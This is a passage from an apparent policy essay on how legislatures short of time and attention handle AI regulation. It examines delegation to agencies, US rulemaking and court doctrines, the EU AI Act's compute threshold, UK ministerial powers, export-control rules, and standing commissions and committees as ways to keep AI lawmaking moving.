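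To test this, they measured the discretion a statute gives the executive branch as r(1 − c). Here r is the share of the statute's major provisions that delegate a decision to that branch, and c is the share of fourteen possible constraints, such as deadlines, public hearings and reporting duties, that the statute imposes. Suppose an AI act has 20 major provisions and 12 of them delegate, so r is 0.6. Discretion is then 0.30 with seven constraints and 0.51 with two. A bill's sponsors can therefore make a grant of power more acceptable to doubters by adding constraints, without reducing the subjects it covers.

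Epstein and O'Halloran applied the measure to 257 major statutes from 1947 to 1992. Congress gave the executive more discretion on technical subjects and less when the president belonged to the other party. Both patterns suggest that an AI bill in 2025 or 2026 would have given agencies broad discretion, because the subject is technical and Republicans controlled Congress and the White House.

Congress most likely didn't delegate because a contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats had to agree too, and any power they granted would have gone to appointees of a president who had called the danger a hoax. That put them in much the same position as under divided government. Some Republicans, like Cruz in his objection to Warner's bill, thought the proposed regulators would have too much power. Delegation spares legislators from agreeing on every rule, but they still have to agree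 on who should write the rules, which was one of the things they disagreed about.

### Patrols and alarms

Delegation saves time only if watching the agency takes less time than writing the rules would have. In a 1984 article on congressional oversight, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways to watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of the agency's work through hearings, audits and reports, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to comment or sue, then waits for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress looks negligent because it mostly relies on fire alarms, which take up little of members' time and let them take credit for fixing a constituent's problem.

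Relying on complaints to alert Congress works better for some AI rules than others. A musician whose voice someone has cloned will notice and complain. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, and outsiders rarely see what a frontier developer does with a model before release. If the danger is a catastrophe, the first complaint may come too late to help. AI companies know at once when a rule costs them money, so Congress would probably hear much more about an agency that regulates too much than about one that regulates too little.

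Legislators can set up better ways to learn of problems, though. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to close gaps in British law, including on mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Both measures would need a statute, but they would alert officials and MPs to problems inside AI companies that they were not looking for.

### Agencies run short of attention too

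An agency can handle many subjects at once because each office works on its own subject. In *Organizing Attention* (2008), Peter May, Samuel Workman and Bryan Jones examine what happens when policymakers suddenly press a new priority on a bureaucracy. Leaders take over decisions from lower levels and have to make them one at a time, and the new priority disrupts the specialists' work at those levels.

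After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, where preparing for terrorism came first. Many critics blamed that shift for the agency's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. An agency that suddenly has to regulate frontier AI could neglect its older duties in the same way, or put AI aside when the next emergency arrives.

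US agencies would also be taking on AI while they shrink. Caputo lists large staff cuts since 2025, orders reducing some agencies to the minimum their statutes require, and a new rule that lets the president dismiss many career officials at will. In Britain, Narayan told the Commons in October 2026 that the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical specialists testing advanced models, but the institute has no statutory right of access to those models. To save time by delegating, a legislature has to give an agency both staff and legal power, and funding for staff comes up for renewal every year.

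### From proposal to rule

Most US agencies make rules by notice and comment, a procedure that dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The table lists the usual steps for a significant rule.

| Step | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agency studies the problem and writes a proposal and an analysis of costs and benefits | Months to years |
| First White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks the proposal | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
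| Public comment | The agency publishes the proposal and anyone can respond | 30 to 60 days, sometimes more |
| Revision | The agency answers significant comments and changes the text | Months to years |
| Second White House review | The same office checks the final version | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Publication | The agency publishes the rule and companies prepare | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule |

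If the two White House reviews, the comment period and the final wait each take their full standard time, they add up to 300 days, not counting drafting. The reviews also partly bring back serial processing, because significant rules from the whole government pass through one office with a few dozen analysts.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, followed 16 rules from start to finish. They took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly fourteen. The Environmental Protection Agency spent three years changing one number in its particle standard, which was a little faster than average.

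A president's term also lasts four years, so an average rule begun on the first day would barely be finished by the last. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make these reports regular. It had not finished the regulation when Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the order.

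### What the courts send back to Congress

Until 2024, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, as long as that reading was reasonable. This rule was called the *Chevron* doctrine, after a 1984 Supreme Court case. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion, admitted while the Court was considering the case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," as Caputo notes. The Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), which requires judges to find the best reading themselves.

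Suppose Congress required safeguards for "high-risk" AI models without defining the term, and an agency applied the term to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have upheld the agency's threshold if it was reasonable. Now a judge decides what "high-risk" means, and the agency might have to start again.

Congress can still hand the decision to an agency if the statute does so explicitly. Adding "as the Secretary defines them by rule" takes seven words and no extra floor time, but getting members to agree to it is harder. Vague wording used to help members who disagreed vote for the same bill, since each side could hope for a friendly agency later. That compromise is less attractive after *Loper Bright*, because vague wording now leaves the choice to judges, while explicit wording forces members to vote on whether they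 trust the Secretary.

The major questions doctrine also makes this harder, because it requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political significance. A federal agency could probably not use a general law against unfair business practices to require licenses for frontier models. But the Supreme Court has left room for broad grants of power. In 2025 it declined to revive the nondelegation doctrine, which would limit how much lawmaking power Congress can give away, even explicitly. Congress could therefore still pass a short AI statute with clear grants of power, but asking an agency to stretch an old law to cover AI because Congress is busy no longer works well.

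On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A senator who mistrusts the president now has less reason to trust an independent agency with AI powers.

### Ten hours to cancel a rule

Congress has a fast way to overturn agency rules. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. Members can then introduce a resolution of disapproval, and for 60 days of session the Senate can pass it by simple majority after at most ten hours of debate. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is void, and the agency can't issue one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law permitting it.

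Presidents rarely sign resolutions canceling their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters most just after the White House changes parties. When Congress receives a rule near the end of a session, it gets a new review period in the next. Congress had used the act to cancel only one rule before 2017, then canceled sixteen in 2017 and 2018.

The Congressional Review Act makes it much easier to cancel a rule than to authorize one, which can take 60 votes and 60 hours in the Senate. An AI rule that took four years to write and arrived in a president's last months could be cancelled, and the cancellation would also block similar rules until Congress found time to pass a new law. Congress would then have spent time both delegating the rule and cancelling it, with no rule in force.

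### Fifty-eight regulations

The executive branch issues AI regulations far faster than Congress passes AI laws. Stanford HAI counts 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016. The 2025 total is more than twice the number of AI laws Congress passed in the whole decade.

The comparison overstates the agencies' output, because 28 of the 58 came from the Executive Office of the President, and the count includes executive orders, which skip notice and comment. Stanford HAI describes five of the 58 in detail. Three date from the last two weeks of the Biden administration: a limit on sending Americans' sensitive personal data to hostile countries, an order to speed up data center construction on federal land, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing conditions for advanced chips and the weights of some models. The other two are Trump's orders replacing Biden's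 AI policy and opposing state AI laws.

None of these five made a developer test a model before releasing it. They deal with trade, data, construction, or earlier rules that the new administration wanted to remove. They are only a sample, perhaps an unusually prominent one, but they suggest that officials acting on their own mostly use powers Congress granted for other purposes, particularly national security. Those powers apply much more easily to exports than to the safety of a model sold at home.

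### A number the European Commission can change

The EU's AI Act is a careful attempt to delegate the parts of an AI law that become outdated fastest. It lets the European Commission change certain details by "delegated act," which amends or supplements a law without a new legislative procedure.

The best example is the AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers of models above the threshold have to test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can argue that a particular model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing it.

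A fixed computing threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations when EU lawmakers began work on the AI Act would have needed about a sixth as many when they agreed on it 32 months later. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets developers use more computing, so more ordinary models exceed the threshold. The Commission may have to lower the threshold as methods improve or raise it as hardware gets cheaper, and lawmakers could not sensibly have settled that in advance.

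To change it, the Commission consults national experts, usually publishes a draft for four weeks of feedback, and sends the final text to the European Parliament and the Council. The change takes effect if neither objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. The process therefore takes four to seven months once a draft is ready. On the same assumption, the computing needed would fall by only a quarter in five months.

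The procedure also reverses the usual effect of a crowded agenda, because an EU delegated act becomes law if nobody has time for it, while a proposal in Congress fails. Parliament and the Council need to consider only the changes that somebody has complained about, much as in fire alarm oversight. They can veto an act but can't amend it, and a veto in Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent.

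EU treaties let the Commission use delegated powers to change only "non-essential" parts of a law. Under the AI Act, it can add uses to the high-risk list only within fields the act already names, such as employment and education, and it cannot ban anything new. The two changes that seemed most urgent in 2025 and 2026 were a later start date for the high-risk rules and a ban on systems that make intimate images without consent. Both fell outside the delegated powers and needed new legislation, the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed the delay, and Parliament and the Council later added the ban. Delegation saved EU lawmakers time on a technical number but not on these two disputed decisions.

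### British ministers ask for speed

The British government left an AI bill out of its 2026 program but included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would delegate an unusual power to relax laws that affect AI. According to the UK government's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a July 2026 guide for businesses, ministers could temporarily change or suspend legislation that blocks a new product. Approved companies would test the product in the live market under supervision, and if the trial went well, the government could make the change permanent. One planned use is an "AI Growth Lab" that would bring several regulators together for products that fall under more than one of them.

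The government first proposed the lab without a bill to support it. In a House of Lords exchange in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, said the lab would need primary legislation, as would many of the government's other plans for AI. He asked for a single cross-sector AI bill instead of provisions scattered across separate bills. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, preferred to regulate most AI where people use it and said the lab would have power to make "rapid temporary amendments to regulation." Another peer asked whether ministers would be barred from ever overriding safety duties. Lloyd promised "robust safeguards" for fundamental rights and safety but did not name any duty that ministers could never override.

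When the bill appeared in the King's Speech, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, reported concerns about weaker safeguards and reduced parliamentary scrutiny. Lawyers call a power to amend an Act of Parliament by ministerial regulation a "Henry VIII power," after the king's use of proclamations to make law. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Long Finance writes that the sandbox power seems to be "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and hopes that it is, arguing that Parliament cannot keep pace with technology. Supporters and critics therefore largely agree about what the bill would do.

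In early 2026, British ministers sought two other powers of this kind, one of them to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services such as chatbots. *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (England and Fox, 2026), a briefing from the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, makes the best argument against such powers. It points out that MPs can accept or reject a ministerial regulation but can't amend it. Parliament would also be granting the power to every future government. Ministers said they aimed to apply existing safety duties to AI companies, but the wording was broad enough to let them create new criminal offenses.

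England and Fox also dispute how much time delegation saves. Ministers had contrasted acting "within months" with taking years, but a short, focused bill can pass through Parliament in weeks, or in days if necessary. Courts can strike down regulations but not Acts of Parliament, so a lawsuit could use up the time saved. The argument is strong for Britain, where a majority government controls the timetable. It would not apply to the US Senate, where a contested bill can take eleven days of session even if it has the votes.

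England and Fox suggest that ministers wanted one of the powers, over children's access to social media, because they were under pressure to show action while a consultation was still running. The government's own drafting guide warns against delegation for that reason. In such cases, delegation gives ministers more time to decide, which is different from saving Parliament's time. The government's October amendment to the cyber bill follows the same pattern, with secondary legislation and industry consultation to come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

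They propose a sorting system. A committee would review each regulation and send the important ones for closer examination, and MPs could approve a regulation on condition that the government changed it. Technical regulations would pass as quickly as they do now. This would focus scarce attention where it matters most, although someone in Parliament would have to know enough about AI to recognize an important regulation.

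### A chip rule without a new law

In 2026, the United States tried both agency rules and legislation on the same problem. Export controls stop companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on them in data centers elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, did not treat cloud computing as an export (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act would have given the bureau authority over remote access. The House passed it on January 12 by 369 votes to 22, under suspension of the rules, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee.

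In November the bureau acted without it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which controls the chips, not the rental service. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

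The rule took effect on November 19, the day it was published, and the bureau is taking comments for 60 days afterwards. Most agencies would have to take comments first. The bureau doesn't, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure when it rewrote the underlying statute in 2018. The time that legislators spent then let the bureau act quickly in November 2026. Congress has granted no similar exemption for rules on the safety of AI models, so the chip rule provides little evidence of how fast such rules could move.

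Leaving the rules to an agency can leave its authority open to dispute. IAPS's policy brief on the bill, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, notes that existing controls do not clearly reach computing that customers rent through the cloud. The bill would have settled the question. Without it, companies have more room to argue that the bureau has exceeded its powers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier data-center deals "contestable."

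Responsibility is also harder to trace. Congress gave this power to the Commerce Department, but BIS (2026), the bureau's own announcement, attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A senator who wanted to question the rule's drafters would have to look outside the bureau that issued it, and presidents usually resist letting National Security Council staff testify.

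### The White House accord

The commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, needed neither a statute nor a rule. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting, and describes internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, with minimum standards for their controls due a month later.

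The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, faster than any legislature or agency could have acted. But Congress delegated no authority, no official gained the power to inspect models, and companies can break their promises without breaking the law. The signers called the commitments "morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more bluntly as an invitation to companies to police themselves.

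Voluntary commitments can still prepare the way for a law. Companies that have already hired auditors have less reason to fight a statute requiring them, and legislators can copy standards that work. But voluntary commitments can also make a law seem less urgent, which appears to be closer to what the White House wanted. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

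### Speed and staying power

The table compares the designs by what has to happen before a rule applies and what can remove it.

| Design | Before it applies | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US agency rule | A statute, then about four years on average | New rulemaking, a court, or a disapproval resolution |
| November 2026 chip rule | Publication, under a 2018 statute | A new rule, or a decision not to enforce it |
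| White House accord | Signatures | Loss of interest by the companies or the president |
| EU compute threshold | Four to seven months after a draft | Another delegated act, if neither Parliament nor the Council objects |
| UK sandbox | A statute, then a ministerial regulation | A time limit, unless ministers make the change permanent |

The American approaches that take effect fastest are also the easiest to undo. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce it, but did not repeal most of it until November 2026. Companies spent those eighteen months unsure which parts still applied. An ordinary rule is formally harder to undo, because a new administration has to repeat the rulemaking and defend its reasons in court, but an agency can quickly weaken the rule by not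 enforcing it.

The EU threshold is likely to last longer because no single election can undo it. A new Commission could abandon the threshold only if neither Parliament nor the Council blocked the change. Parliament and the Council granted the Commission the power to make such changes for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless one of them objects, and either can withdraw it at any time. This design is the best of them for legislators who are short of time because they can control the outcome without having to act. But it depended on an agreement that took years to reach, and it covers only details.

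Britain's sandbox powers would allow quick and potentially permanent rule changes, so weak scrutiny is more worrying than it would be for temporary ones. They also wouldn't help legislators who want stricter rules for frontier AI, because the powers are meant to relax existing rules.

Open Magazine reported in September that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Trump could write its terms into government contracts by executive order, but he could not require every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor without statutory authority. A court might well treat that requirement as a major question and look for clear authorization from Congress. The shortest route to a lasting audit rule would then be a brief enabling law, which would need either 60 Senate votes and floor time or a place in the next defense bill.

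## Can a standing commission or committee keep working when the legislature turns elsewhere?

An agency needs a statute before it can regulate frontier AI, and somebody has to work out that statute while most legislators are busy with other subjects. One proposal is to make a separate body responsible for AI legislation and have it keep meeting whatever the legislature is working on. Commissions and committees have very different powers. An advisory commission studies a subject and makes recommendations, which legislators are free to ignore. A few commissions have had the power to make proposals that take effect unless the legislature stops them, or that are guaranteed a vote. A permanent committee is part of the legislature and can approve bills.

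| Body | Expertise | Drafting | Floor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory commission or office | Adds some | Adds some if it writes bill text | No help |
| Commission with automatic effect or a guaranteed vote | Adds some | Adds some | Saves a lot, once a statute creates it |
| Permanent committee | Adds some if it keeps its staff | Adds some | No help |

### Closing military bases

By the 1980s, most members of Congress accepted that the US military had more bases than it needed, but few would let the Defense Department close one in their own district. A 1977 law required lengthy studies and notice to Congress before any large closure, and the department closed no major base for about a decade. Congress then authorized independent commissions in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005.

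1. Congress passed a statute authorizing one or more rounds of closures.
2. The secretary of defense published a list of bases to close or shrink.
3. The commission toured bases, held public hearings and wrote its own list, which could differ from the secretary's.
4. The president accepted the whole list or sent it back, but could not edit it.
5. Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution. Under the statute, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, days in a recess of more than three days did not count.
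6. If Congress did nothing, the department had to begin the closures within two years and finish within six.

Under the fifth step, a crowded agenda helped the closures, because a Congress with no time for the list had in effect approved it. Opponents had to pass a resolution rejecting the list through both chambers. The president had already accepted the list and would presumably veto the resolution, so in practice they needed two-thirds of each chamber. One chamber voted on rejection in each of the five rounds, and opponents never came close to that margin. They did best in 2005, when they lost 85 to 324 in the House.

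The all-or-nothing rule addressed a different obstacle, favor trading among legislators. A senator can usually save one base this way, because keeping it open adds little to the budget and colleagues may want the same help later. Under the rule, colleagues could save that base only by giving up the savings from the entire list.

The statute also limited debate on a resolution of disapproval to two hours in each chamber, compared with the 60 hours that a contested bill can take in the Senate. Committees rarely have a deadline to act on a bill, but the Congressional Research Service explains that the Armed Services committees did, and members could take the resolution away from a committee that missed its deadline. This stopped anyone from quietly blocking the resolution, so members from affected districts got a public vote, lost it, and could tell voters that they had fought the closure. The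 Congressional Research Service (2019) describes the commission as a third-party mediator, meant to insulate closures from political considerations in both branches.

The five rounds closed more than 350 installations, and officials estimated that they saved the Pentagon $12 billion a year, according to Roll Call (2014).

But the procedure could not start a new round without Congress. The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in 2015 and Congress refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* (2015). The cost of the 2005 round had probably put members off. The Government Accountability Office found that its one-time costs had risen from an estimated $21 billion to about $35 billion.

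Members also agreed on the goal of base closure, which is not true of most AI rules, and argued over which districts would lose bases. A similar commission might work for an AI question of that kind, such as which federal computing centers to merge. Preemption is harder because the two sides want opposite results, and each would think a commission's package could make it lose without a vote.

### A board with no members

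The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to hold down Medicare spending. Medicare's chief actuary would compare projected spending per patient with a target. If the projection exceeded the target, the board's fifteen members had to propose cuts, which would take effect automatically. Congress could replace them with other cuts of the same size, but it needed a three-fifths vote in the Senate to avoid cuts altogether. If the board failed to produce a proposal, the health secretary had to write one.

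The board was permanent, which made it stronger on paper than the base-closure commissions, but it never met. Its members needed Senate confirmation, President Obama never nominated any, and the actuary never projected spending above the target. Critics said the board would ration care, although the law forbade that. In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish it, and Congress did so three months later in a large budget bill.

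The political differences probably mattered more than the differences in design. Members of both parties had supported the base-closure law, while no Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act and plenty of Democrats came to dislike the board too. The board was also an indefinite threat to hospitals and doctors across the country, whereas each base-closure commission published one list and disbanded. The low projections make this a slightly unfair test, since automatic cuts never came due and nobody knows whether they would have survived. Still, a standing AI board could also go without members under a president who thinks the danger is a hoax.

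A committee has less power when its proposals are guaranteed a vote than when they take effect automatically. Congress tried the guaranteed vote in 2011, when a law ending a standoff over the debt limit set up a joint committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If seven members agreed on a text by November 23, both chambers had to vote on it within a month, by simple majority and without amendments. The members did not reach agreement, even though the law called for automatic spending cuts if they failed.

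This is about as close as Congress has come to testing whether bills fail for lack of time or lack of agreement. The committee had reserved floor time, protection from the filibuster, expert staff, and a penalty for doing nothing. It lacked only agreement, and it produced no bill. A guaranteed vote for an AI commission would therefore help a proposal that already had broad support and was waiting for floor time, but would do little for the bills on offer in September 2026.

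### Commissions that only advise

Congress created two advisory commissions in the same 2018 defense act, one on AI and one on cybersecurity. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose fifteen members came from industry, universities and former government posts. The commission published its final report, which was more than 700 pages long, in March 2021. The table tracks six of the report's most prominent proposals.

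| Proposal | Outcome | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for chip factories | Enacted | Defense act for 2021, then the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
| A new foundation for technology research | Partly: the National Science Foundation gained a technology directorate | CHIPS and Science Act |
| A shared national computing resource for AI researchers | Partly: a task force to plan it | Defense act for 2021 |
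| $32 billion a year for nondefense AI research | Not enacted | None |
| An academy to train technologists for government | Not enacted | None |
| A White House council on technology competition | Not enacted | None |

Of the six proposals, one became law in full and two in part. Even that may overstate the commission's influence, because senators had introduced a bill for chip subsidies nine months before the final report. In May 2024, three years after the report, the Senate AI Working Group (Schumer and three colleagues) was still urging Congress to reach the $32 billion "as soon as possible." The proposed computing resource moved from the commission to a task force, then to a bill, the CREATE AI Act. According to the Office of Senator Heinrich, one of its sponsors, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in one Congress, but it had to be reintroduced in the next.

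The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published about 80 recommendations in March 2020. Congress put roughly 25 of them, including the creation of a national cyber director in the White House, into the defense act that became law on January 1, 2021. A later proposal to require operators of essential services to report cyberattacks became law in a spending package in March 2022. Almost all the proposals that became law were in bills that Congress had to pass anyway.

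Several things could explain the gap between the two commissions. Four sitting members of Congress served on the Solarium Commission, including both co-chairs, and they could press their colleagues. Its staff turned the recommendations into more than 50 pieces of draft legislation, so committees didn't have to. The AI commission also supplied bill text, but it had no sitting legislators. The subjects differed too. Defending networks against foreign hackers has few open opponents and fits easily in a defense bill. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, but having legislators as members looks important, since outsiders depend on someone in the legislature to spend time on their advice.

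Both commissions closed in late 2021, as their statutes required, but some of their work continued outside government. Schmidt founded a private successor, and Solarium members kept tracking their recommendations from a think tank. By their count, about half of the recommendations were fully in place in 2024, but only a little more than a third were a year later, after cuts to the government's cybersecurity staff. The tracking preserved a record of what Congress had promised but could not prevent the decline.

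### Six years to a law on self-driving cars

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which Parliament set up in 1965 to keep the law under review, is the closest example of a standing body that keeps working while legislators attend to other matters. In 2018 the British government asked it and its Scottish counterpart to review the law on automated vehicles. The commissioners had to work out who is liable when a car drives itself, who may license such a car, and when a company may advertise one as self-driving. They held three rounds of public consultation and made 75 recommendations in January 2022.

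The government did not introduce a bill based on that work until November 2023, 22 months later. The bill passed both houses in about six months, and the Automated Vehicles Act became law on May 20, 2024, two days before the prime minister called an election. Parliament had gone through the end of Brexit, a pandemic and four prime ministers since the review began. Most of the difficult analysis continued anyway, and the recommendations were ready when the legislative program had room for a bill. The act still leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

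Two rules make the Law Commission harder to ignore than most advisory bodies. Under a 2010 agreement, a department has to tell the commission that it seriously intends to change the law before a review in its area begins, and a minister has to respond within a year of the report. A 2009 act also requires the government to report to Parliament each year on the proposals it has not carried out. Neither rule guarantees a vote on the proposals.

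Because of the requirement for serious intent, the commission mostly takes on subjects where ministers already want a law, so its success rate partly reflects its choice of subjects. British ministers have not decided that they want a law on frontier AI. If they did, three years of consultation would be slow for a technology that changes so quickly, although a review begun in 2023 would be finishing about now.

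### The office Congress closed

The Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s, was the US Congress's standing source of technical advice for 23 years. It produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board, so neither party could easily steer it. Its staff stayed long enough to build expertise, but the office didn't draft bills or influence the floor schedule.

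Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising a smaller government, and they looked for savings in Congress's own budget. The House cut its committee staff by about a third, and the 1996 budget for Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment, which had cost about $22 million a year, only enough money to shut down. Supporters of the office pointed to its politically balanced board and the quality of its reports. Critics answered that a report often took a year or two and arrived after the vote it was meant to inform. That delay would be a far more serious problem for AI.

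Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office could reopen with only an appropriation. The House included $6 million to reopen it in a 2019 spending bill, but the final law left the money out. The Government Accountability Office expanded its technology team that year and now does some of the same work.

A permanent body can lose its money in any annual budget. Congress must take up spending bills every year, so it considers the body's funding even when it has stopped paying attention to the subject, and few voters defend an office that gives long-term advice.

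### Ten bills in one day

Permanent committees are better protected because members build careers in them, and they keep working on AI when the floor does not. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee approved ten AI bills in one sitting, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), from the office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat. In an opening statement that day, Lofgren credited both the committee's own study and the Bipartisan AI Task Force, a temporary House panel that published 89 recommendations in December 2024.

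This is a fair example of advice surviving a change of Congress. The task force dissolved, but some of its members sat on the science committee and continued its work there. Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the task force, was a sponsor of one of the ten bills, the AI Security and Innovation Act. But committee approval adds to the number of bills waiting for the floor, and these ten still needed votes in the House and time in the Senate.

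Several committees also share responsibility for AI. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles consumer protection and technical standards, Judiciary handles liability and copyright, Banking handles export controls, and Armed Services handles the military's own systems. A single AI committee would spare sponsors from negotiating with four chairs, but each chair would have to give up some jurisdiction.

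Congress has a poor record of concentrating authority over a subject in one committee. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission complained that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it proposed one main committee in each chamber. Congress adopted most of the commission's other major proposals within three years, but although it created homeland security committees, the older committees kept much of their authority.

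The Senate Intelligence Committee, created in 1976, avoided the problem. Eight of its original fifteen seats went to members of the four committees that had previously shared the subject, so those committees kept a say in it. It began as a "select" committee, meaning one that a chamber creates by special resolution, but it has its own staff and can subpoena witnesses and send bills to the floor.

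### A Senate committee on AI

In the autumn of 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the leaders of both parties asking for a select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, published by his office, describes a panel with bipartisan leadership, subpoena power and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations." Gallego argued that Congress did not have to settle experts' disagreements about timelines or probabilities before responding. On September 29 he introduced a resolution to create the committee, according to Targeted News Service. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a similar committee the same day.

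After Democrats won the Senate, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote on November 19 to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals for majority leader, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation. The letter proposed considering a select committee with the power and resources to keep up with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). By the next day, Senate Democrats were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

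Hickenlooper wrote, tactfully, that the new committee could "complement" the existing ones. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, would normally become its chair in January. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October that she had already published a framework for AI regulation with a federal role in testing. If the select committee could write and approve bills, it would take AI from a committee whose likely chair has a plan for regulating it. If it could only recommend bills, Cantwell would lose no authority, but the select committee's proposals would have to wait with other bills at Commerce, Judiciary and the other committees.

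The second version is easier to create but much less useful. It would add expertise and perhaps help with drafting, but also another step before a bill reached the floor. Reserving seats for the chairs of the existing committees, as on the Intelligence Committee, might be a workable compromise. House Democrats did something similar in December 2025, when they set up a commission on AI to meet throughout 2026. Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reports that the senior Democrats on the science and energy committees became co-chairs because of their positions.

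That commission also shows that months of organized discussion did not settle how to regulate AI, even within one party. Its members were Democrats, and it was supposed to prepare policies for a Democratic majority. Six months later, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, with a leading House Democrat undercutting a bipartisan draft.

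A Senate select committee would start further from the votes its bills needed. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so a contested bill would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and it would need 67 votes to override a Trump veto. Bipartisan leadership could help win the first four Republicans, but probably not the seven more needed for an override.

The committee would also influence which AI problems get attention. Lewallen points out that giving an issue priority also gives priority to the advocates and conflicts that come with it. Gallego's list includes national security, jobs, children, elections and energy. A committee that tried to cover them all would have a crowded agenda too, and the subjects with the most organized advocates would probably get the hearings.

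### Commissions as a way to postpone

Harold Wilson, a British prime minister who appointed several royal commissions, reportedly joked that they take minutes and waste years. The AI record offers some support for his complaint. When Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the kill-switch bill in September 2026, Paul proposed a study committee instead. Cruz, who blocked Warner's safety board, has sponsored a bill for a commission on AI ethics and human dignity with the Georgia Democrat Raphael Warnock. News From The States reported that the bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

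Schumer's forums are a more interesting case because he did want legislation. At the first one, in September 2023, he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand (Fortune, 2024). The roadmap that followed in May 2024 did not propose specific legislation (The Washington Times, 2024). The process took eight months of a 24-month Congress and ended just as floor time was becoming scarce. Schumer's question was too general for a show of hands to settle much, and the forums did not push participants to answer harder ones, such as who should test models and what should happen to state laws.

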